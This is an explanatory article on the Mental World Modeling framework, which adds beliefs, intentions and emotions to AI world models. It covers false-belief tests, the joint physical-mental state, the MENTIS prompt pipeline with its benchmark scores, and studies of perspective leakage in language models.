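# Mental World Modeling: adding beliefs and intentions to AI world models

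## World models, theory of mind and the study in brief

Mental World Modeling (MWM) is a framework for AI systems that predict what people will do. Its premise is that such a system must track what people believe, want and feel as well as where things are. The framework is part of research on world models, which represent the present state of an environment and predict how it will change, often in response to an action. Most world models so far cover physical properties, such as the positions and movement of objects and the layout of a room.

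Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, show what this leaves out with a domestic scene. Someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only objects locates the mug correctly and predicts that she will go to the cabinet. But she still believes the mug is where she left it, so she will go there instead. A model that also represents her belief can predict this. The object-only model gets the physics right but has no record of what she believes, so sharper video or more exact geometry would not correct its prediction.

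### What a world model is

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. An organism with such a model can try out several actions in its head before it commits to one. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) traces the phrase "world model" to Craik and dates its first use in neural-network research to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Like the organism Craik described, an AI agent with a world model can compare the predicted results of several actions and discard the bad ones without carrying them out.

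The term has since spread to so many kinds of system that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". The paper defines the term broadly. A world model is any learned representation of how an environment is built, what condition it is in or how it changes, as long as it helps a system make sense of that environment, predict events or choose actions. On this definition, a world model need not reproduce everything. A model of the atmosphere, for example, captures only what weather forecasting requires. What a model can leave out depends on its purpose, and a model meant to predict people has good reason to include their beliefs.

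Fei and Zhao sort current work into three families by what the model predicts. One family learns compact representations. The model compresses its input into a much smaller internal description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting the next camera image in full. The Dreamer systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues work this way, and Dreamer 4, from 2025, trains agents entirely inside its own learned world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, learns from internet-scale video, and its predictions can then guide a robot through tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The strength of this approach is abstraction, which lets the model drop visual detail that doesn't affect what happens next.

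Video generators are another family. They show the future as video, and some let a user act inside it. Fei and Zhao's examples include Genie 3 and Sora 2, and both have dated quickly. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with synchronized dialogue and more accurate physics, but a notice now attached to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) lists the product as unavailable as of April 26, 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, the company dropped both the model and the app when it cut side projects that used a lot of computing power. Google followed Genie 3 with Genie 4 on October 28, 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it is the company's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, and that only selected testers could use it at launch. A user can describe a new character or a change in the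 weather while the simulation is running and see what follows, for a few minutes at a time.

Models in the remaining family build persistent three-dimensional worlds that a user can move through, edit and export. Fei and Zhao's main example is Marble, which World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes as a model that makes such worlds from text, images, video or a rough 3D layout. The company has since built a successor to the model behind Marble. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced it in September 2026 as a single model for text, images, video and 3D, and the company released it on November 12. Atlas reconstructs real scenes in 3D from a handful of photographs and also generates up to a minute of video, so it belongs to two of the families.

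Fei and Zhao object that all of these systems treat people as just another kind of moving object. Their example is a navigable 3D apartment where someone keeps medicine. The model can include the kitchen and the way to it, but not where each person thinks the medicine is, whether anyone dreads taking it, or what would be a rude way to offer it.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes characters who speak with the user and with each other, and credits Google's Gemini models with reasoning that helps keep a simulation coherent. Such a system may well carry some implicit information about what its characters would know or want. Fei and Zhao's narrower criticism of video generators still applies. By default, these systems don't maintain explicit variables for what someone falsely believes or privately intends, so a developer has no such variables to read, check or correct. Google DeepMind also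 lists accurately modeling interactions between users and several independent agents as an unsolved research problem. That is not quite the same problem as missing beliefs, but it is hard to see how anyone would solve it while ignoring beliefs.

Others had already noticed the gap. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review from January 2026, separates physical from mental world models and lists true and false beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions among the contents of a mental one.

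### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to oneself and others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can see mental states. An observer has to infer them and can then use them to predict behavior.

A test for this ability has to use a false belief. If Tom believes his keys are on the hook, and they are, a child can correctly say where he will look by thinking only about the keys. Tom will look somewhere other than where the keys are only if his belief is false.

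Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test in *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983). In their story, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. When he comes back for the chocolate, the child listening to the story has to point to where Maxi will look. The youngest children, aged three and four, tended to point to where the chocolate really was. Most children over six pointed to the cupboard where Maxi had left it.

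Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a simpler version in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Most of the typically developing preschoolers and most of the children with Down's syndrome correctly chose the basket, but 16 of the 20 autistic children pointed to the marble's real location. All the children could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning, so poor memory or inattention cannot explain the wrong answers. At least in this task, most of the autistic children could keep track of the marble but not of Sally's belief about it.

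The scene with the mug is this test in a new setting, and a world model that tracks only objects gives the same answer as the children who failed it. Fei and Zhao want a world model to do more than pass the test. The classic task ends once Sally has looked in the basket, but a world model has to continue as Sally finds the basket empty, gives up her old belief, and perhaps begins to suspect Anne. They treat mental states as variables that change as events unfold, so inferring them once is not enough.

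### Hidden states and partial views

Fei and Zhao start their formal framework from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard way of describing how an agent interacts with a world it cannot see in full. The state is a complete description of that world at one moment, and the agent never has direct access to it. Instead, the agent receives an observation, such as the light that reaches an eye or the readings of a sensor, and chooses an action based on what it has observed so far. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the current state and the action, usually with some element of chance. This step is called a transition. The agent then gets a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

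Suppose a robot is looking for a mug in a kitchen. The state includes the mug's position behind a cabinet door, but the robot's camera shows only the door. Opening the door changes the state, and the next observation includes the mug.

The word "Markov" adds the condition that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still makes a difference. For example, the woman's belief about her mug comes from something she saw earlier, and it still determines where she will walk. A state that contains only the current arrangement of objects omits her belief.

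MWM keeps the loop but changes two things. In the usual applications, the hidden part of the state is physical, like the mug behind the door. Fei and Zhao let it include a false belief, a private intention, an emotion or a social norm. They also change whose view is partial. A robot's world model is normally part of the robot and helps it handle its own uncertainty. In MWM, the world model is outside the scene and holds the whole state, while the target, the person whose next action it has to predict, acts only on what she can perceive, know and infer. The model can thus place the mug in the cabinet and still predict that the woman will walk the wrong way. This outside view is complete only in theory, because a working system has to guess the state, including people's mental states, from a story, pictures or a video.

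World Labs uses the same loop to classify world models by what they output: renderers produce observations, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. MWM fits best among the simulators because it mainly produces a next state. It is an unusual simulator, though, because World Labs describes a state in terms of objects, positions, velocities and properties, and requires a simulator to have sound geometry and physics.

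### The study

Hao Fei of the University of Oxford and Yiran Zhao of the National University of Singapore posted *Mental World Modeling* (2026) online on July 29, 2026. On August 3, Fei submitted it with a short summary to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers. Later that month, gen-ai.news' *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (2026), which condenses a report by The Decoder, highlighted the finding that a weaker language model equipped with the framework can outperform a stronger one.

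A system built on MWM keeps a joint state that combines the physical and mental states of a scene into one world state. It renders the target's observation from this joint state, then simulates the next joint state that an action would produce.

Fei and Zhao illustrate the steps with an example in which Alice has hidden a gift in the closet and Bob is searching the living room for it. The joint state includes where the gift and Bob are, that Alice wants to keep the surprise, and that Bob does not know where to look. If Alice is the target, her observation consists of what she can see (Bob searching the wrong room) and what she can infer (he still does not know where the gift is). She then speaks to Bob and points toward the kitchen. In the physical part of the next state, Bob is searching the kitchen and the gift is still in the closet. In the mental part, Bob thinks the gift may be in the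 kitchen and Alice thinks her surprise is safe.

The example is a good one because Alice's gesture gets Bob into the kitchen only by changing what he believes, not by exerting any force on him. A model without his beliefs would therefore have no basis for predicting even his physical movement.

To test the framework, Fei and Zhao built MENTIS, a pipeline of prompts that takes an ordinary language model through these steps without any training. They tried it with eight language models, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, on Menti-Bench, their own set of 448 fictional scenes, each with six possible next actions for the target. They scored the models by final-action F1, which on this test stays close to the percentage of correct answers. The models averaged 63.3 when they simply read the scene and picked an action, and 87.9 with MENTIS. The best model with MENTIS, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol,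 reached 90.7, while people who did the same task scored 98.5.

Fei and Zhao call these eight language models "world models" because of their role in the pipeline. They did not test Dreamer, Genie, Marble or any other system from the three families described above. The scores therefore compare different ways of using a language model. The argument that existing physical world models would get the mug example wrong is based on how those models work, not on tests of them.

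Fei and Zhao draw two claims from the experiments. The first is that explicit mental modeling is necessary for predicting human decisions, above all in social and interpersonal scenes. The second is that the main limitation of current systems is in simulating transitions, the steps from the present joint state and an action to the next joint state, and that researchers should work on this before improving how the present state is represented. Both claims concern prediction only. The simulator is meant to be approximate and does not reproduce anyone's conscious experience, and Fei and Zhao warn against taking the scores as evidence that a language model has a theory of mind.

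## A world state that includes minds

MWM's joint state is a pair, s = (p, m), where p is the physical part and m is the mental part. Fei and Zhao keep the two together because a mental entry often makes sense only alongside a physical one. For example, "disappointed" is hard to interpret without knowing what the person expected and what then happened.

### What each half contains

The physical half covers objects, characters, relations and the environment. An object has lasting properties, such as its size and material, and changing ones, such as its position, whether it is broken, or the words on its display. "Characters" here means people's bodies, including their pose, gaze, facial expression and speech. Relations record where things are relative to one another, which things touch, and which block the view of others. The environment includes the time and place, the light, the noise and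 how crowded the room is.

The physical half, p, holds roughly what a camera and a microphone could pick up, so it includes a lot of social evidence. If Bob lowers his head and speaks quietly, both facts go into p. Whether he is ashamed, relieved or lying goes into m.

For each person, the mental half has nine entries. Fei and Zhao illustrate most of them with a traveler waiting for a train.

| Entry | What it records | Example |
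|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, occupation or role | Alice, a teacher |
| Beliefs | What she takes to be true | The train is delayed |
| Attention | What she is focusing on | The display |
| Goals | What she wants to happen | To catch the train |
| Intentions | What she has decided to do | To wait |
| Emotions | What she feels | Anxiety |
| Dispositions | Lasting preferences, values and personality | She prefers quiet places |
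| Norms | Rules and customs | People greet each other politely |
| Constraints | What she must or must not do | She cannot push others |

Other entries in m describe a group's own mental state, such as a basketball team's belief that it is losing. Entries for attitudes and roles link people to objects, groups or each other. For example, one person may distrust another or be another's teacher. A last entry describes the atmosphere of the whole scene, such as tense or festive.

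The categories overlap slightly. The main taxonomy separates norms from constraints, but the fuller version in the appendix lists obligations and prohibitions under norms. Not every scene needs every category. For someone alone in an unfamiliar building, m may include only where she wants to go and what she believes about the layout.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The core of this list comes from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want to see a film tonight and also want to stay in and work. Once she intends to see the film, she stops weighing the two, works out how to get to the cinema, and turns down conflicting plans. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats a well-known definition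 of intention, "choice with commitment", from a 1990 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, and adds that people need not intend every side effect they expect. The filmgoer expects to spend money on a ticket, but that is not what she set out to do.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the idea into a design for software in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995). A BDI program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately and uses them to choose what to do. One of their applications was an air-traffic management system for Sydney airport.

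MWM keeps goals and intentions apart for the same reason. Two travelers may both believe the train is late and want to get home, but one has decided to wait and the other to find a taxi, a difference their beliefs and goals don't capture. BDI programmers gave an agent beliefs and intentions to reason with, while Fei and Zhao put them into an outside model of other people and add emotions, norms and relationships.

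*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts of BDI produce behavior together by simulating pedestrians on a map with 24 places in six categories. A pedestrian picks a category according to her preferences, chooses a place in it from those she believes are open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. Every place is in fact open, so if she avoids her favorite because she thinks it is closed, only her belief has changed her route.

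### What the framework does not claim

Fei and Zhao's simulator includes variables such as "belief" and "anxiety" because they help predict what a person will do. It records that a character is anxious, for example, because anxious people act differently. This is not a claim about what anxiety feels like or whether anything in the computer feels it. The characters in their experiments are fictional, so they have no real experience for the simulation to reproduce.

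The world model is separate from the person it describes, so it can be accurate even when that person is wrong or biased. Handing someone a cup might be an apology, a trick, an act of obedience or a kindness, and the model records which in m.

A real system has to infer all of this from behavior and context, but any finite record of what someone did fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, as Doering and colleagues point out. They assume that behavior comes from a BDI structure, or at least that a model can represent it as if it did. Fei and Zhao make the stronger assumption that mental states are among the causes of behavior. The weaker assumption is enough for prediction. But editing a belief in the model to find out what a person would do if she changed her mind requires the stronger one, because an entry that only correlates with the behavior could give the wrong answer.

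### The argument for a joint state

Why should a model keep both halves? Fei and Zhao give a short proof, which they call Property 3.1. Write P(a | p, m) for the true probability that the target takes action a in the state (p, m). The argument against a physical-only state then goes as follows:

1. Two states, (p, m₁) and (p, m₂), have the same physical half but different mental halves.
2. The target tends to act differently in them, so P(a | p, m₁) and P(a | p, m₂) are not equal for at least one action.
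3. A predictor that sees only p receives the same input in both states, so it has to give the same probabilities in both.
4. At least one of its two predictions is therefore wrong.

Suppose the woman in the mug example goes to the cabinet 95% of the time if she saw someone move the mug there, and 5% of the time if she didn't. A predictor given only the mug's location must assign the same probability in both cases. If the cases are equally common, the best estimate is 50%.

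The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy such a predictor loses, which depends on how often pairs like this occur. If only one woman in a hundred misses the move, a predictor that always answers "cabinet" will be right about 94% of the time. Fei and Zhao hold that social scenes routinely contain such pairs. They accept that some tasks do not, and say that a controller closing a robot's fingers around a cup doesn't need MWM. They define the value of mental information as the difference in outcome between choosing an action from the full state and choosing it from p alone.

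The argument against a mental-only state is the same, with m and p swapped. If two states have the same m but different p, and the target acts differently in them, a predictor given only m will make the same prediction for both and must be wrong about at least one.

Fei and Zhao mention tasks in which people have similar goals but different physical access to things, but the proof requires the whole mental half to match, including beliefs. If a woman knows that a fallen shelf blocks her way to the table, her beliefs already differ from those of a woman with a clear path, and a predictor given only m could use that difference. The argument works when the physical difference hasn't yet changed her beliefs. For example, she may be about to turn around and see the mug in front of her, or to pull at a drawer without knowing it is jammed. In the drawer case, the physical half affects what she tries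 to do less than it affects the result. A world model has to predict the result too, so it still needs p.

### What the physical history can reveal

The case for mental variables is weakest at step 3, which assumes that the predictor receives only the present scene. Suppose it also receives the last minute. In one version the woman watches a hand move the mug, and in the other she is looking away. The present layout is the same in both, but the histories differ, so the predictor can give different answers. Fei and Zhao's taxonomy classifies gaze as physical, and a system could learn that people who look away while an object moves tend to go to its old position, without any variable called "belief". Property 3.1 therefore proves that the present physical scene is not enough, but not that a world model needs explicit mental variables.

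The same issue comes up in models that predict what a computer will display after a click. Two identical screens can behave differently because of what the user did earlier. For example, what "paste" does depends on what the user last copied. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) proves that the current screen, plus some information recovered from the history, is enough to predict the next screen, and it defines the smallest such addition purely by the difference it makes to the prediction. For the mug, the addition would be whether the woman saw the move, which plays the same role in the prediction as her belief.

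There is good evidence that neural networks can recover hidden states in this way. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by simple automata that respond to each other. Each automaton had a hidden memory, but the training data contained only visible behavior. The networks still formed a separate internal estimate of each automaton's memory, which a linear readout reproduced almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing one estimate with another changed the networks' predictions almost exactly as it should have, though not for every process tested. The "beliefs" in the title are the networks' estimates of the automata, which have no beliefs themselves and are far simpler than people.

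Language models seem to do something similar with stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two small models that read false-belief stories. Researchers found that the models had separate representations of what a character believes and of what is true from the reader's all-knowing viewpoint, and that altering these representations changed the models' answers. But the representation of the character's belief was not very dependable. Changes in wording that should have made no difference disturbed it, while the all-knowing representation stayed fairly stable.

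Defenders of explicit mental variables could reply that a good state is compact. Fei and Zhao describe the mental state as a summary of whatever in the past still matters, so a model doesn't have to go back over everything that has happened. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a rival mental world model, also updates a person's mental state continuously. POMDP theory supports this approach. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that an agent can replace its entire history with a probability for each possible hidden state and lose nothing it needs to choose the best action. Tracking minds separately also makes the state smaller. Under Ehrlich and colleagues' formulas, a model of two automata with three hidden states each and three possible signals needs 10 dimensions to track them separately and 26 to track every combination.

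All this is a reason to keep a summary, but not yet to divide it into beliefs, goals and emotions. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an alternative, the predictive state representation, which uses only things an agent can observe. It might record a 95% chance that the woman walks to the table when she wants coffee and a 90% chance that she looks surprised when she gets there, instead of recording that she thinks her mug is on the table. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) treats this and the usual set of probabilities over hidden states as two finite summaries, either of which can yield any prediction about the future. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that the internal variables of a learned world model need not each have a physical name.

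Another reply is that some mental states leave no trace. If Alice has decided to hide a gift but hasn't yet done anything that gives the plan away, no record of her movements will contain it. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) states the general point that a hidden state can carry more information about what comes next than the complete history of observations. This gives the full state an advantage in theory, but it doesn't help a working system much, because the system has to infer Alice's intentions from the same evidence. If nothing in that evidence points to her plan, the system can only guess, and a direct predictor with the same background knowledge could make the same guess.

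*Mind or Message?* (2026) suggests how easily a system that relies on what people say can miss their private states. In the simulation it examined, each agent had private priorities. Agents correctly reported their partner's beliefs about those priorities 72.5% of the time, but those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The agents were tracking their shared conversation rather than the private facts behind it. States that leave no trace in words or actions probably matter less in Menti-Bench. Fei and Zhao rewrote its text stories to show what characters do and say rather than state what they think, and people who worked from the scenes alone got nearly every answer right.

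The best reply is that people can read and edit explicit variables. Doering and colleagues argue that a model trained only on past behavior can predict where a person usually goes but not where she would go if she believed a certain place was closed. Their network has to predict her destination from its estimates of her beliefs and desires and her path so far. When they marked a place as closed in her beliefs, the network gave it a lower probability, "though in a complex way". Its accuracy was competitive with that of a similar network that also learned to estimate beliefs and desires but did not have to base its predictions on them. The main benefit of explicit variables in this experiment was therefore that the researchers could edit them.

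The work on automata shows that editing is also possible without named variables. But Ehrlich and colleagues could find the right part of the network only because they knew how the automata worked, and Doering and colleagues needed the simulator's true beliefs to train theirs. Nobody has such labels for real people. MENTIS avoids the need for them by having a language model write the entries in ordinary words, but later steps might ignore those entries. Fei and Zhao suggest testing future systems by changing a belief or a norm and checking whether the predicted observation and next state change with it. They consider a representation that fails this test to be a summary rather than a state. They report no such test of MENTIS.

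Experiments are needed to show whether explicit variables also improve predictions. Jiang and Wang (2026) audited 113 works in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* and note that their audit does not show that successful systems need accurate explicit world models. Fei and Zhao's tests, including one that removes the mental half from the pipeline, address the question more directly than their proof does. Even the baseline that simply picks an answer reads the whole story, so it has the history that the proof leaves out. If it does worse than MENTIS, Property 3.1 cannot explain the difference.

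### Norms, groups and uncertain beliefs

Property 3.1 also suggests a way to check each entry in the taxonomy. If people would act differently in two states that differ only in that entry, the entry adds something.

Social norms can help predict what someone will do even when the physical scene doesn't show them. In one Menti-Bench scene, Amy wants to finish a painting at her dorm desk, but Lisa has left a sports bag on the chair in front of it. Earlier that week, Lisa had told Amy to ask before moving her gear. The correct answer is that Amy asks Lisa to move the bag, and the closest wrong answer is that Amy moves it herself. Either action would clear the chair, but asking is the better prediction because of Lisa's earlier request, which nothing in the room's present layout shows.

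It is less clear whose mind the rule belongs to. If Amy had forgotten it, she would probably just move the bag, and Lisa would still be annoyed. A model therefore needs to represent what each of them thinks the rule is. The taxonomy allows for this because each person has a separate norms entry. But a system that listed the rules of the place under everyone's name would be wrong about, say, a visitor who doesn't know that people take off their shoes in this house. She will walk in with her shoes on, and only her host will consider it a breach.

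Atmosphere is harder to defend as a separate variable. It is hard to imagine one meeting being tense and another relaxed if they match in every thought, feeling, relationship and physical detail. "Tense" seems to be shorthand for what the people in the room feel and notice. The shorthand is useful, but a single word for the whole scene hides differences in how people experience it, as when a party is festive for the host and awkward for a guest whose former husband has just arrived.

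The shorthand may also give the target too much information. Fei and Zhao's formula for what the target infers about other people takes the scene's atmosphere and people's actual attitudes toward each other as direct inputs. Someone who has just walked in may have noticed neither. Fei and Zhao say that the target does not read other minds directly, and they call the error of giving her facts she cannot know "perspective leakage". But the formula doesn't limit these inputs to what she has noticed, so an implementation has to do that.

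Group beliefs are sometimes shorthand as well. "The team believes it is losing" may mean only that most of the players believe it. But a group's position can differ from what its members think. Suppose a three-person committee will hire a candidate only if she can both teach and do research. One member thinks she can do both, one thinks she can only teach, and one thinks she can only do research. If they vote on each requirement separately, both pass two to one and the committee hires her, although two of the three members think she falls short. A model could not predict this result from the members' private opinions without the voting procedure.

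Fei and Zhao's taxonomy gives groups the same kinds of entry as individuals. The abridged data format in the appendix includes a group's beliefs, goals and emotions but not its attention, dispositions or intentions. That listing leaves out optional fields, so the full format may include these three. If it doesn't, a system could record that a team wants to win but would have no proper place to record its decision to play defensively.

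The most serious difficulty is representing uncertainty. MENTIS stores a person's beliefs as a single piece of text, as did an earlier proposal for mental world models in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). Text can describe mixed states, such as being relieved and guilty at once, and beliefs that no programmer thought of in advance, whereas the pedestrians' beliefs are limited to a fixed list of 24 places, each open or closed. But text doesn't provide definite probabilities or a rule for revising them.

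It also makes two kinds of uncertainty easy to confuse. Suppose an entry reads "the mug may be on the table or in the cabinet". The woman may be unsure where the mug is, in which case she might ask someone or check both places. Or she may be sure, but the system doesn't know which place she has in mind, in which case she will walk straight to one of them. *Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by making a person's beliefs part of the state and storing the system's estimate of that state, with its uncertainty, separately. The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments.

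Fei and Zhao acknowledge that their format records mental states as if someone had observed them, when they are hypotheses. They want later systems to keep several ranked hypotheses or a full probability distribution. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method that already does a version of this for text. It carries several written hypotheses about a person's mental state through a story and adjusts the weight of each along the way. In the mug example, such a system could begin with "she thinks it is on the table" and "she thinks it is in the cabinet", and shift weight to the first when she turns toward the table.

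## From a scene to a predicted action: how MENTIS works

MENTIS is a fixed sequence of prompts that ends in a simple calculation. It first has a language model write out the scene, the target's view of it and the result of each of the six options. A direct prompt would instead give the model the story, the question and the options, and ask for the letter of the answer. Fei and Zhao require the system to build the future that an option leads to before it may choose that option.

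The table lists the six stages. In it, x is the scene, s the joint state, o the target's observation, aₖ the action described in option k, s′ₖ the state that would follow that action, and rₖ the value of that future. Everything except x is an estimate. The last column gives the error types that Fei and Zhao use to classify failures.

| Stage | Operation | Output | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State parsing | x → s | The physical and mental state of the scene | State omission, state hallucination |
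| Target observation | s → o | What the target can perceive, know and infer | Perspective leakage |
| Action decomposition | option k → aₖ | The physical and mental parts of each option | Action misparse |
| Branch simulation | (s, aₖ) → s′ₖ | The next joint state under each option | Physical transition error, mental transition error |
| Value evaluation | s′ₖ and its context → rₖ | Three scores per option, a ranking and a possible veto | Evaluator error |
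| Decision | highest rₖ → letter | The answer | None |

A fuller account of the scene with Amy's unfinished painting and Lisa's sports bag shows what each stage has to get right. Earlier in the week, Amy touched Lisa's bag to clear a chair, and Lisa made a rule that Amy must ask before moving her gear. Now Amy is painting watercolors at her desk, with a note on her drawing board reminding her to finish some campus trees that night. Lisa suggests going out to play sports, and Amy agrees to join her for a while. After the games, Lisa gets back first and drops the bag on the chair, where it hides the drawing board. She says she assumed Amy had finished painting for the day. Amy then walks in carrying a bottle and a towel.

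The question is what Amy should do next. In the correct answer, option A, Amy puts her things down, says the painting still needs attention and asks Lisa to move the bag. In option D, Amy moves the bag herself while Lisa stands nearby.

### Parsing the scene

The state parser turns the story into the joint state, s = (p, m), and is prompted to write it as JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can check and compare. For Amy's scene, the physical half of the gold annotation places the bag on the chair, the drawing board out of sight behind it, and the bottle and towel in Amy's hands. The deciding information is in the mental half. Amy believes the unfinished painting is on her desk, while Lisa falsely believes that Amy has finished for the day. Amy wants to complete the painting tonight and to correct Lisa without blaming her. The norms include Lisa's rule about her gear.

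If the parser leaves out the rule, an error called state omission, nothing in the state distinguishes A from D. In the opposite error, state hallucination, the parser adds something the story doesn't support. It might write that Lisa put the bag there to punish Amy for leaving the games late. An empty field for Lisa's emotions encourages the parser to guess like this, and Fei and Zhao list over-inference of mental states among their system's weaknesses.

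The parser's mistakes are hard to undo because the evaluator works from the parsed state and what the other stages derive from it. In Fei and Zhao's description, the evaluator's input does not include the original story. If the parser misses Lisa's rule, the evaluator cannot recover it unless an option happens to mention it, whereas a model that answers directly could still find it by rereading the story.

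MENTIS also takes in images and videos at this stage. A picture story has one to five images and a short text that sets the scene. The prompt tells the model to quote any caption inside an image word for word as narration, work out the order of events, and keep track of who can see what.

The models in the study take still frames rather than continuous video, so a program selects the frames. It looks for scene changes and adds regularly spaced frames to cover stretches with few changes. It then merges selections that are too close together and keeps the total under a limit. Each frame comes with its time in the video. A speech-recognition model transcribes the soundtrack, and the parser matches lines to speakers where the frames show who is talking.

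This procedure can lose evidence about minds. A quick glance may fall between two frames, which matters if the question is whether someone saw the mug move. A transcript usually omits tone of voice, so if Amy's scene were a video, the transcript would contain Lisa's remark about the painting but probably not whether she sounded apologetic or impatient.

### What the target can see, know and infer

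The next prompt turns the joint state into the target's observation. Fei and Zhao write this operation as a function with a physical and a mental part:

o_phys = Ω_phys(p; κ)

o_ment = Ω_ment(p, m; ρ)

The letter κ stands for the target's perceptual access, which includes where she is, what is in her line of sight and how far she can hear. The letter ρ stands for her social and cognitive perspective, which covers her role, earlier beliefs, relationships, the norms she is aware of and her ability to reason about other minds.

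Perceptual access determines which signals reach a person, and social perspective affects how she interprets them. In Fei and Zhao's example, Alice and Bob both see Jack crying. Alice knows he was expecting a prize, so she infers that he is disappointed. Bob knows that someone has just saved Jack from danger, so he infers that Jack is relieved.

The mental part of an observation covers the target's awareness of her own state and her inferences about other people. A first-order inference is about what another person believes, wants or feels, such as Amy's inference that Lisa wants people to ask before they touch her gear. A second-order inference is about what the other person thinks about someone's mind, such as Amy's inference that Lisa thinks Amy has no more plans to paint. Any of these inferences may be wrong, and a correct observation preserves the target's mistakes. The output format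 labels each inference with its order.

Where the target has no access to a fact, the prompt tells the model to write "Unknown". In Amy's scene, the gold observation marks the exact position of the drawing board as not observed because the bag is in the way. Amy still believes that the painting is on her desk, which is compatible because the observation covers what she sees now and the belief covers what she remembers. The annotations of the full state also use "unspecified", which means only that the annotators left a detail open. A system may fill in an unspecified detail without penalty, but filling in an unknown one is perspective leakage.

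An observation that gives the board's position would be a leak, and Fei and Zhao note that several of the wrong options look better after such a leak. In the mug example, a leak would ruin the prediction, because if the woman's observation included the mug in the cabinet, the system would probably predict that she goes there.

Fei and Zhao define a leakage rate and a separate rate for leaks that change the chosen option, but they report neither. Some leaks seem likely, because the model that writes the observation has already read everything the target doesn't know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes this all-knowing viewpoint as a common source of theory-of-mind failures in language models.

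An earlier method, SimToM, tries to correct for it. *Think Twice* (Wilf et al., 2023) introduced the method, drawing on the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position and reasoning from there. With the first prompt, the model identifies which events a character knows about, and with the second, it answers the question from the character's point of view. The observation stage of MENTIS does the same job as the first prompt, but it filters a structured state instead of a story.

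In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) measured how often facts hidden from a character appear in its replies. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics mention, in Spanish, a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. The language model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. Each scene has a second version with a different object and place, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

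Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above guessing. This happened even though most of the models correctly answered a separate question about what the character could hear and understand. The hidden information also affected actions. In tests on four of the models, changing the hidden fact shifted the characters' choice between two places to search by 49 to 63 points, which is the same mistake as sending the woman to the cabinet.

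MENTIS ran on proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zhang found much less leakage in newer models from these companies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol almost never leaked, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 5.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points when the scene only listed the character's languages, though more reasoning effort reduced this to 3. Leakage also varied with the input format. Presenting the same kind of scene differently raised it from 0.5 to 13 points for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0 to 21 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. MENTIS has its own format, so its leakage rate has to be measured separately.

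Zhang also tried a prompt that resembles the observation stage. The model first listed what the character could perceive and understand, and then answered from the list. This cut leaks by about 65% on average, but it worked only when the list left out the hidden fact, and two of the models included that fact in 53% and 91% of their lists for foreign speech. A program that edited the story before giving it to the model did better. It replaced events the character could not perceive or understand with whatever the character could still observe, such as someone appearing to put something away. The average leak across four kinds of hidden event fell from 60.7 points to zero. The program needs a correct record of who perceived what. A game may keep such a record, but MENTIS has to infer it from the story.

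When a language model does the filtering, it can also remove too much. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, examined 50 false-belief questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo answered with SimToM. The model treated events the character didn't know about as known in 18% of the questions, and known events as unknown in 30%. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves before Owen moves it to a bottle. The filter deleted the radish's original location, and the model then answered that Liam would look in the bottle. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, so current error rates are probably lower, but Zhang found the same problem in newer models. Six open-weight models became 41 points less likely to use private messages their characters had received when they filtered the scenes themselves.

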